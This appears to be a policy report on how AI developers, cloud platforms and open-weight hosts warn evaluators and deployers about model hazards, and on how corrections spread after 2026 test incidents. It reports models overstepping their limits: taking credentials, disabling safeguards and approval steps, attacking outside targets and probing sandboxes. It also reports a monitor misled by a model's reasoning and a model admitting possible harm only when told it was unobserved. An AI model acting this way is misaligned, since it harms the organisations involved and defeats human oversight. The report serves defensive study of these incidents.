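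Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed a patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. The spoken handover took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no control group and did not assign hospitals at random, so other improvements over the same period could explain part of the fall. The rate of harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes a general change in the patients or in the reporting of events less likely. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction in errors. The hospitals introduced all the parts of the programme together, so the study can't show how much the mnemonic contributed.

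I-PASS gives some support to using a standard record and having the recipient repeat it back, but much less to the connection test. If an incoming doctor accurately repeats a wrong diagnosis, this confirms only that both doctors believe it.

No comparable trial seems to exist for AI evaluations, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Irregular and AISI cite none to support their changes. One reason may be that serious incidents are too rare to count easily. Suppose one simulation in 10,000 causes an incident and a handover record halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 470,000 runs with the record and as many without it. They would need more if many runs shared the same setup.

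A smaller experiment could count the mistakes engineers find before a test starts. Researchers could build practice environments with deliberate mistakes, such as an open connection, a target that shuts down early or a prompt that forbids the only solution. They could randomly assign teams of engineers to use either the handover record or their normal procedure. This would show whether the record helps people find the kinds of mistake that led to the 2026 incidents, though it would not measure how much harm the record prevents.

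## Warning organisations that use a model through an API, a cloud service or restricted access

Most deployers open an account, accept the terms and connect the model to their own software through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. They learn about the model's dangers from documents that developers and cloud platforms write for all their customers. Unlike evaluators, they can't refuse to start until the developer has completed its part of a handover record.

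### What a deployer receives

A company considering GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, can find the fullest account of the model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condenses the card into seven points. Programmers probably spend more time in the developer documentation, because they need it to make the model work. Its page for this model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with recommended uses, reasoning settings and size limits.

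Usage policies and contracts mostly govern what the customer does. Microsoft, for example, makes customers of Foundry, its AI model platform, responsible for reviewing the catalogue descriptions and the developer's model cards, choosing a suitable model and taking measures to keep their use within its policies. Making customers responsible for reading the card doesn't help them find the few passages that should change how their engineers set up the model.

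A contract can also oblige the supplier to pass on information. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, advises companies to ask whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and reach the company's own. The advice followed the incidents in Irregular's test environments, which some of the affected organisations learned about only when Anthropic told them. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for a similar clause requiring the supplier to disclose a model's known behaviours before the customer connects it.

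Large customers may also get private briefings, which seldom become public. The best-known case is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which launched in February 2023 using an OpenAI model. Within days, users were publishing its hostile and bizarre replies. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and explained that long sessions could confuse the model. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch not to move too fast, because reducing inaccurate and strange answers would take time. Neither company appears to have published the warning, so outsiders cannot tell how specific it was or who at Microsoft received it. If the report is right, one of OpenAI's closest partners launched despite a warning, and a clearer document would probably have made little difference.

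### GPT-6 Astra on AWS and Microsoft

Astra was the first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. The rating means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one OpenAI test, Astra produced a working exploit against a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. Irregular found that Astra could exploit browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI also treats the model as "High" for biological and chemical risk.

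AWS made Astra generally available five days after OpenAI published the card. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) promotes the model's reasoning, writing and computer use. AWS's technical documentation page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives prices, regions, interfaces and sample code. It links to OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub but includes no risk ratings or test findings.

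Microsoft began offering Astra through a limited-access programme on 3 September and later announced general availability to all Foundry customers. Microsoft's original launch post contains more safety advice than AWS's page but, like that page, omits the Critical rating.

| Finding | OpenAI's card | OpenAI's overview | AWS's model page | Microsoft's launch post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical cyber rating | Given, with test results | Given | Absent | Absent |
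| High biological and chemical rating | Given, with test results | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Overstepping in ordinary work | Rates and four examples | About half as many serious flags as the previous model | Absent | "Most aligned model to date", attributed to OpenAI |
| Simulated attacks outside a test's scope | Rates under two sets of instructions | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Reasoning harder to monitor | Detailed results | Summarised | Absent | Absent |
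| Planted instructions | Attack success rates | "Significantly more robust" | Absent | Advice that on-screen content may be designed to influence the model |
| Limits of OpenAI's monitoring | Uncovered interface named | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The finding that reaches deployers most intact is the reassuring one, that Astra is the "most aligned model to date". It is well supported, since Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of OpenAI's behavioural tests. But it only compares Astra with older models, and deployers need to know what Astra still does wrong.

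OpenAI tested this by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation. Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials. A company giving Astra 10,000 similar tasks a day would expect about six flags for serious misbehaviour daily, although OpenAI cautions that the results do not directly measure safety outside the company.

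OpenAI describes four of the serious cases, all of which began with an ordinary request. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. When asked to make an emergency change, it altered a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code into production. In the third case, it got around an application's access controls to add test users. In the fourth, it set up a recurring agent with far broader permissions than the job required and turned off the approval step.

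Microsoft recommends precautions that fit these cases well: limited credentials, approved resources, human checkpoints before consequential actions, and activity records. It also states that its own controls do not remove the risk and that customers are still responsible for configuring them. An engineer who follows this advice is better prepared than one who has read only AWS's page. But without the examples, the advice looks like standard security guidance that a busy team might put off until after launch.

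The other omitted result that could easily change a deployer's setup comes from an AISI test, which placed Astra in simulated cyber exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Most deployers will never run such exercises, and Astra may have behaved differently because it often suspected a simulation. Even so, adding one sentence cut the rate about 30-fold, which makes it an easy precaution for any agent with network access.

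AWS's omissions may come from OpenAI's developer documentation. AWS recommends Astra for "complex reasoning, coding, computer use, research, and document creation", which matches OpenAI's developer page word for word, so AWS probably took its description from there rather than from the card. If platforms copy from that page, OpenAI could warn many more deployers by adding a few lines about hazards to it.

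Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from a small company that resells access to models, states in one sentence that the model is rated Critical, that OpenAI requires an application for access to the most advanced security capabilities, and that the general release refuses some cyber requests.

### Whether the monitoring covers the cloud route

OpenAI added a system that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions. The system can pause or end a conversation and alert a business customer's security team. It runs while Astra works, so Astra can complete a harmful action before the system intervenes. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may also miss some misbehaviour.

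OpenAI applies the system to ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex, and the Responses API, but not to the Chat Completions API, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Some requests through the Responses API lack the identifiers needed to link them to each other. For these, the system can monitor each request and send alerts, but it cannot follow the whole task or pause it automatically.

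AWS offers Astra through both of these interfaces. OpenAI writes in its overview that it has added monitoring to all tool-using work in its "external deployment of Astra", but a customer cannot tell whether this includes a copy of the model that AWS serves. OpenAI's description of the monitoring does not mention AWS or Microsoft, and AWS's page does not mention the monitoring. A customer that reads the card and buys through AWS might assume it has a protection that it doesn't. It should ask AWS in writing whether the monitoring applies, and do its own monitoring until it gets an answer.

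Deployers that build their own agents should also check the instructions they give the model. OpenAI trained Astra to follow a confirmation policy, which specifies when the model must get the user's approval. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, unauthorised transactions occurred in 6.8% of cases without the policy and 4.3% with it. The model exposed data at about the same rate without the policy (4.3%) as with it (4.5%). Limits on what data the model can reach therefore matter even when the policy is in place.

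### General and restricted access

Developers increasingly release one model by two routes, with full safeguards for general customers and reduced safeguards for approved organisations.

OpenAI offers restricted access for cybersecurity through Daybreak, also called Trusted Access for Cyber. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Daybreak Blue is the more permissive setting, but monitoring stays on and individual members must also turn on stronger account security to use it.

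The setting greatly affects what the model will do. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw can be used in an attack. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on an organisation's own systems, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

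A partner can use these figures to judge how useful the model will be and how much damage a thief could do with a stolen account, but they reveal little about what the model might do on its own initiative. The card includes two results on that question from difficult cyber exercises, and they differ. OpenAI planted shortcuts outside the assigned target, and Astra never attacked them, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4% of cases. In AISI's test, Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when its instructions did not mention the internet. OpenAI points out that its own test covered only two planted services, so a Daybreak partner should plan around AISI's less favourable result.

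OpenAI gives customers summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the raw text, but AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in its long simulated cyber runs. If this also happens in live use, partners that monitor Astra themselves would have to rely mainly on its actions and network traffic.

Anthropic gives its Mythos 5 partners the model without cyber safeguards. When it published its practices for outside evaluators on 31 August 2026, it exempted users of safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5. It promised companion practices for Mythos 5 partners "soon" but gave no date. These partners therefore still had no public equivalent at least two months after the model's system card was published.

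The evaluators' rules would need changes to suit deployers. By default they require a sealed environment, but a bank that uses Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its own live systems has to connect the model to those systems. The requirements for an explicit scope and live monitoring would work well for deployers too. The hardest question is how much access to grant the model. Narrow permissions limit the damage a model can do, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to bypass restrictions most often when it lacked the access a task required.

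A partner can reduce this conflict by giving the model a way to ask for more access and having a person answer, because an automatic reply is not enough. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognising in its reasoning that they were automated.

### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

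Restricted partners know that some protections are off, but a protection also failed for Anthropic's data vendors without anyone knowing. These vendors supply contractors who chat with Claude models and rate the answers, which Anthropic uses in training. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers missed these conversations for eleven months, from May 2025. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

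The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off the blocking and the logging, so no record of suspicious messages reached a reviewer. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits many vendors could not have screened out people seeking to make known chemical or biological weapons. It also thinks such a person could probably have got a job testing the models for weaknesses. Anthropic had not considered the vendor platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. It later raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

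To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors and other users of the platforms had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing for weaknesses. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the testing transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both legitimate and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

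That conclusion is plausible but is based on a limited check of the testing transcripts. About 378 of the flagged transcripts came from weakness-testing, where a malicious contractor could most easily have hidden misuse. If the sample came from that group and contained no misuse, up to about 9% of the group could still have been misuse, at 95% confidence. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous questions.

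The vendors were working for Anthropic, so they were not deployers in the usual sense, but deployers face the same problem. When a developer states that a model "has" a classifier, this may be true of the model's main route but not of the route the deployer uses. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the problem, even though it had access to the settings and transcripts. It now thinks other undiscovered faults of this kind are more likely than it had believed.

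A direct test would have caught this fault on the first day. The developer could publish a harmless phrase that its classifier always blocks, and each customer could send the phrase through its own connection after every change to the setup. If the model answered, the customer would know that the classifier was off. A written assurance would not have helped, since Anthropic's staff would have given it in good faith. The test would not, however, show how well the classifier recognises real threats.

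### How much general customers need to know

One argument for telling general customers little is that safeguards already limit what the model will do. A customer whose model refuses almost all requests for exploits has no obvious use for a detailed account of what it could do without those safeguards. Long warnings also take time, and some of their contents could help attackers. This argument is fairly strong for dangerous capabilities. For example, a shop using Astra to update customer records does not need to know how quickly the model can break into a browser.

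The argument is much weaker for behaviour. Classifiers that block weapons advice or malicious code look for harmful requests, and none of OpenAI's four examples involved one. What went wrong depended on which tokens, databases and deployment tools the model could reach, which only the deployer knows. OpenAI cannot see that a customer's debugging agent runs on the same machine that stores the customer's payroll credentials, and the customer may see no reason to separate them until it learns that the model has taken credentials during debugging.

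General customers can therefore do with less detail than restricted partners about capabilities, but they need much the same information about behaviour. For Astra, a platform could put most of it in a short notice:

> OpenAI rates this model Critical for cybersecurity. The standard version refuses most advanced cyber requests. It has occasionally used credentials and changed safeguards without permission in ordinary coding tasks. Give it only the access each task needs, and state in its instructions which systems and networks are off-limits. OpenAI's monitoring does not cover every interface, so check whether it covers yours.

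It is unknown whether deployers would act on such a notice. No published survey or interview study seems to show how many of them read system cards, who in the company reads them, or what they change afterwards. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which lists twelve questions companies should ask about their AI systems, including what outside systems their agents can reach and whether their logs would reveal an incident. None is about whether anyone has read the developer's safety findings. One firm's list proves little about its clients, but it suggests that even careful advisers may not think of these documents as a source of practical instructions.

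Cloud platforms could find out more easily than anyone else whether customers read warnings and act on them. AWS could count how many customers follow the link to OpenAI's safety hub before they first use Astra. It could also show the short notice to a random half of new customers and compare the permissions each group gives its agents a month later.

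## Warnings attached to downloadable models

A developer that offers its model through an API can still change the safeguards, watch for misuse or close an account. It gives up that control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights), run them on their own machines and alter them. The developer therefore doesn't know whom to warn. For example, Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that people with enough computing power can run Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, without contacting the company.

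Developers post the warning alongside the model's weights, usually in a model card, which describes the model, and sometimes in a licence, which sets the terms for using and copying it. The model runs without either, so deployers can use it without seeing the warning. Open weights let outside evaluators test the model and publish their findings without permission, but deployers may not come across the results.

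### What OpenAI told gpt-oss deployers

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. It also warns that businesses will, in some contexts, need extra safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's own products. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build and maintain the systems around these models.

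The card's introduction does not specify which contexts or safeguards OpenAI had in mind, but later passages give more detail. Deployers often set rules in a system message, whose instructions should outrank anything a user types. In one test, the user tried to get the model to say a phrase that the system message forbade. The user succeeded about 22% of the time with gpt-oss-120b and 36% with gpt-oss-20b, compared with 8% for o4-mini, which OpenAI served through its API. A company that switched from o4-mini to gpt-oss-20b and kept the same system message could therefore find its rules much easier to override. OpenAI suggests further training as one way for deployers to make the models more robust.

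The card also warns deployers not to show users the model's raw reasoning without filtering or summarising it. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on this reasoning so that deployers could monitor it for misbehaviour. It may therefore contain invented content or language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies.

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that deployers can use to build classifiers. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* adds prewritten policies for it. These tools make the extra safeguards easier to build, but they only help deployers who know they need those safeguards.

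### Testing a deliberately worsened version

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI did not release these versions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even they did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

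Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the versions they made more dangerous were less capable overall than OpenAI's o3, which was below the "High" capability threshold. They thought the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models. Their comparison may exaggerate that increase because they did not modify the competing models in the same way. The comparison also dated quickly, as two of the competing models came out while OpenAI was still testing and developers have since released much stronger ones.

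Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) saw an early draft and unpublished details of the method, and could question the researchers for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

This kind of assessment suits open weights because it does not depend on anyone reading the warning or keeping the safeguards. It is much less useful for judging the risk of accidents, such as a company's customer assistant ignoring its system message, which is a problem even if the model cannot help anyone make a weapon. Ordinary deployers are also the people most likely to act on a written warning, since attackers have no reason to.

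Most of the card's safety scores describe the models as OpenAI released them. Wallace and colleagues altered the models so that they refused almost no unsafe requests, with little loss of general ability, so a deployer using an altered version cannot assume that the original scores still apply.

### From OpenAI's card to a popular copy

Most people who download gpt-oss probably see a page on Hugging Face before they see OpenAI's card. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* is the download page for the larger model. Unsloth's *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* offers the smaller model, mostly in compressed versions, in a format suited to personal computers. It had 194,945 downloads in one month in 2026, and its description of the models is nearly the same as the one on *gpt-oss-120b*. ggml-org's *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* offers another conversion of the smaller model, which was produced automatically.

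| Warning | OpenAI's card | OpenAI's 120b page | Unsloth's 20b page | ggml-org's 20b page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cannot revoke access or add protections later | Given | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Deployers may need extra safeguards | Given | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| System messages are easier to override than with o4-mini | Given, with test results | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Do not show raw reasoning to users | Given, with the reason | Given, without the reason | Given, without the reason | Absent |
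| Route to the full card | Not applicable | Direct link | Direct link | Only through the name of the original model |

OpenAI left three of the four warnings off its own download page for the larger model. Unsloth's page has the same warning as OpenAI's, so the biggest loss of warnings happened before anyone outside OpenAI had copied anything. Both OpenAI and Unsloth do, however, tell readers that the models will not work correctly without a particular message format.

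OpenAI's download page uses the name "model card" for both itself and the longer document it links to. An engineer who has read only the short page could therefore honestly say she has read the model card.

OpenAI also posted a usage-policy file of only 201 bytes for gpt-oss-120b. The version for the smaller model, OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY*, has two sentences, one expressing a hope for safe and responsible use and the other requiring users to obey the law. Unsloth's file list has no such file, but deployers lose no information about hazards without it. Hugging Face labels the files in both lists "Safe", including the weights. The label refers to its scan for malicious code, but a hurried reader could think it means the model itself is safe.

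Other copies have less. A gpt-oss-20b copy from a user called drwhall, in *gpt-oss-20b-gguf*, carries the notice "No model card".

### Newer open-weight models

DeepSeek's V4, a leading Chinese open-weight model family of 2026, also comes with a separate model card. On acceptable use, the Chinese version of the card refers API customers to the company's terms of service. For people who download the weights, it lists only the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets people use, copy and modify the material without limitation. OpenAI took a similar approach with gpt-oss, whose usage policy adds little to a permissive licence.

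The English version of DeepSeek's card refers readers to the model's Hugging Face page for instructions on connecting the downloaded model to other systems. That page is a better place than the separate card for a warning meant for engineers.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) requires a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before it can resell the model as a cloud service. Interconnected notes that almost all cloud platforms that resell models are above this threshold. The condition is commercial, but it could also be useful for safety because Moonshot can use it to identify its largest hosts. Moonshot could use the same agreement to require these hosts to show customers a warning.

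NVIDIA, which hosts Moonshot's model, lists details of the training data as "Undisclosed" on its *Kimi-K3* page and explains that Moonshot's card does not give them. This would be a good practice for safety tests too, because a blank could mean that the developer found no problem, ran no test or kept the result private.

Checklists can make documentation look better than it is. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) compared the documentation for three open-weight models and recorded whether each linked to a usage policy. It credited gpt-oss-20b with one, but that policy consists of two sentences about good intentions and the law.

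### How much documentation disappears

Models on Hugging Face have long been poorly documented. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models had model cards in October 2022. Only 17.4% of those cards, covering about 7% of all the models, had a section on limitations. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had one.

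*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces documentation from original models to their descendants, which include models that someone has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) or compressed. The data covered 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, about 67% of which had a model card. Where parent and child both had cards, the parent's was about twice as long on average. About 30% of descendants' cards contained wording indicating that software had written at least part of them.

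The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, or about 48,000. Most changes were towards more permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits some uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the agreement. Uploaders who replaced it on a descendant model most often chose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which contain neither rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Some uploaders may also have picked a familiar licence from the list.

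These figures measure length, wording and licence type, not whether a safety warning was kept. A short card with a prominent link to the original could serve a deployer better than a long one, and a long card may never have contained a warning. The study also counts only the family relationships that uploaders recorded, and uploaders who leave out the parent model's name may also be careless about other documentation.

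*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with acceptable-use policies were gaining share of downloads from fully open ones. This finding and that of Laufer and colleagues could both be true, because the 2025 study counted downloads, while Laufer and colleagues counted licence changes between parent and child models. Developers may be attaching more conditions to popular models while the people who adapt those models remove those conditions.

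*Economies of Open Intelligence* also found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from an original. Most downloads were therefore of originals or their direct descendants, so better warnings on those models' pages would reach most users.

### Keeping a warning attached

Each Hugging Face page can begin with a header that software can read. The header of *gpt-oss-20b-BF16*, another copy of the smaller model, names the original model and the licence. OpenAI's own header for gpt-oss-120b has a licence field but nothing about hazards. A developer could add one, as in this illustration, where the last two fields are invented:

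```
base_model: openai/gpt-oss-20b
license: apache-2.0
hazard_notice: Add input and output filters. Do not show raw reasoning to users.
notice_applies_to: original weights only
```

Software that loads the model could display the notice and wait for the operator to confirm it. This would reach engineers who never open the card, but only if the software's developers supported the field. Operators can also automate the confirmation. The ggml-org page provides a command for connecting the model to an agent program called OpenClaw, and the command includes the option "accept-risk", so anyone who pastes it in presumably accepts a risk notice without reading it.

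A user can delete a notice from a copy of a model with one edit. The record *Delete USAGE_POLICY* shows a user called Kenan023214 removing OpenAI's two-sentence file from a copy of gpt-oss-20b. The file contained nothing important, but a detailed warning would have been just as easy to remove.

Warnings would be harder to lose if the pages of derived models inherited them. Hugging Face could show the original model's notice on the page of every descendant that names that model. The ggml-org page has no warning text but names its parent, so the notice would appear there without any work by ggml-org. It would need a label explaining that the developer wrote it for the original weights. Otherwise a deployer might assume that a version someone had trained to stop refusing requests still had the original's protections.

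Hosting platforms could also have duties, such as rejecting uploads that have no model card or do not name a parent model. A platform could recognise exact copies by comparing files, though altered weights are harder to match. Writing the missing cards by hand would be practical only for popular models. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 such models, each card took a Hugging Face employee about 40 minutes. At that rate, writing cards for the roughly 613,000 models without one in Laufer and colleagues' data would take about 200 working years. Downloads of the 42 models rose moderately afterwards, so uploaders may have their own reason to write better cards.

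A platform can also require people to identify themselves and accept terms before downloading a model. This gives the developer a list of the first recipients, but any of them can repost the weights without these requirements.

| Remedy | Someone deletes the notice but still names the parent | Someone deletes the parent's name too | Someone reposts the copy, without the notice, on another site |
|---|---|---|---|
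| Notice in the copy's own header | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Notice inherited from the parent's page | Reappears | Lost | Lost, unless that site shows inherited notices |
| Platform checks on uploads | Platform can restore it | Platform can restore it if it recognises the files | No effect |

None of these remedies works for weights that people share privately. Only changes to the weights themselves, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, are included in every copy, and later training can undo them. If a model's download page has no warnings, the deployer should find the original developer's model card, then test the exact file it plans to use.

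## Corrections and new warnings after handover

An accurate warning can become misleading within a few months if the developer releases a new version of the model or changes its safeguards, or if people see the model do things that no test had revealed. Anyone still relying on the old warning then needs a correction.

### How a warning goes out of date

Behaviour can differ greatly between versions of a model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a test with coding tasks that models could not finish without probing the boundary of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A warning about Mythos 5 would therefore overstate this danger for a partner that had moved to Mythos 5.1.

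An old warning can also understate a danger. Anthropic scored its models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, the later Mythos 5 about 4, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. An evaluator who prepared for Mythos 5 using results from Mythos Preview would have expected less biased reasoning. Each average comes from only 60 runs. Anthropic also built the scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models, so the comparison may make the newest models look better than they are.

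Information about safeguards also becomes outdated. After the incidents in Irregular's test environments, Anthropic checked whether the monitor it uses to review its models' past actions would have caught them. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A partner with a similar monitor could run the same comparison in an afternoon, but only if someone tells it about the problem.

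### The Irregular warning by date

The warning about the open internet connection in Irregular's environments is unusually easy to trace, because several of the companies have published dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 23 July | Anthropic began its review and stopped its own cyber tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identified three incidents |
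| 27 July | Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notified OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notified Meta and Google (exact days not public) |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI published its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirmed its case |
| 14 August | Irregular published its account |
| 18 September | Google confirmed its case |

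The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May during the same Irregular tests, and that Irregular confirmed the cause was the same as in the earlier cases. In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real company, as in Anthropic's Opus 4.7 runs. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all the "relevant labs" in late July. Google therefore knew about the incidents for about seven weeks before it confirmed them, which it did only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

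Google thought public disclosure was unnecessary because Gemini had not damaged the companies, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It notified authorities and made sure the three companies knew. Irregular had fixed the known faults by September, so Google's silence probably did not leave anyone exposed to the same open connection. But it kept other evaluators from learning that a fourth developer's model had behaved similarly.

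When several developers use the same outside evaluator, one mistake can affect them all, but the evaluator can also warn them all. Irregular ran similar tests for four developers, so its mistake affected all four. It also knew which developers to warn, and it told OpenAI two days after Anthropic had raised the alarm. Irregular also told Meta about Meta's own incident, according to Business Standard's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. If each developer had built its own tests, a fault at one might not have affected the others, but nobody would have had an obvious reason to warn them.

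This route reached only Irregular's customers. A public notice could have reached AISI before it began its own test on 25 July, but Anthropic published its notice five days too late.

Irregular's public account was also incomplete. On 14 August, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented. Further down, it referred to only "some of the relevant parties". Readers of the opening would have concluded that Irregular's fault had affected three developers. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could have given the number of affected customers without naming them.

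The warning became less accurate as others retold it. The Irish Times counts the Hugging Face intrusion among the cases involving Irregular, but OpenAI describes it as separate from them. The difference matters to engineers, who would look for a flaw in the sandbox in one case and an open connection in the other.

"Misconfiguration" may not fully describe what happened. An unnamed source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on how to run the tests, which typically allowed internet access. If so, each customer should have waited for Irregular to fix a setting and also compared assumptions with its other evaluators.

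*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) concludes that the incidents were mainly a failure of supplier management. This explains well why the models could reach the internet, but not why some of them kept attacking after seeing signs that the systems were real. Anthropic changed its mind about why they continued.

### Anthropic's revised diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic thought its models had attacked real systems that they had mistaken for simulated ones. By 31 August, it was describing the incidents as an operational failure together with two alignment problems.

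Anthropic published the full correction on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

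Some of the new evidence came from questioning Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the run. Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Neither result proves what the model believed, but both make its claim that it believed it was in a simulation a poor explanation for its actions.

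In July, Anthropic was also reassured that the research model had stopped by itself, but its later replays showed that this was unusual. Google now offers similar reassurance by pointing out that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Google does not appear to have published any replays, so its reassurance also calls for caution.

An evaluator who had read only the July account would have checked its network connections, corrected any false statements in its prompts and listed the systems in scope. These were the right steps for a test that was supposed to be offline, so the mistaken diagnosis probably did little harm to evaluators running such tests.

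Anthropic suggested in July that telling Claude about its internet connection might have changed its behaviour. This was more likely to mislead an evaluator who wanted to keep internet access on, and who could have taken it to mean that an honest prompt was enough. Later experiments with Mythos 5 by Anthropic and AISI gave much stronger reasons to restrict the connection itself.

A deployer would probably have changed nothing in July, since the account described a mistake in somebody else's test. Anthropic still thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack. But the September results are harder to dismiss, because the sandbox test covered software engineering, data work and running computer systems, and Mythos 5 often probed the sandbox's boundary there too. The 59% rate will not apply to routine work, which usually has a permitted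 solution, but it gives deployers another reason to let their agents ask for more access.

### What a correction should contain

A correction should identify the affected versions, state what has changed, go to everyone who received the earlier warning, and explain what they should do. It should also quote the statement it replaces, because many recipients will have copied that statement into their own documents.

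Irregular's August post lacked much of this. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the post did not give the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised it for giving no dates and not naming anyone responsible for the fixes, and said an outside reader could not check any of the claims. By contrast, AISI's report on its own test named the models, counted the unsanctioned actions and stated when AISI detected them.

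The illustration below turns Anthropic's September findings into a short correction.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected version | Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 show the behaviour less often. |
| Statement replaced | 30 July: the models attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated. |
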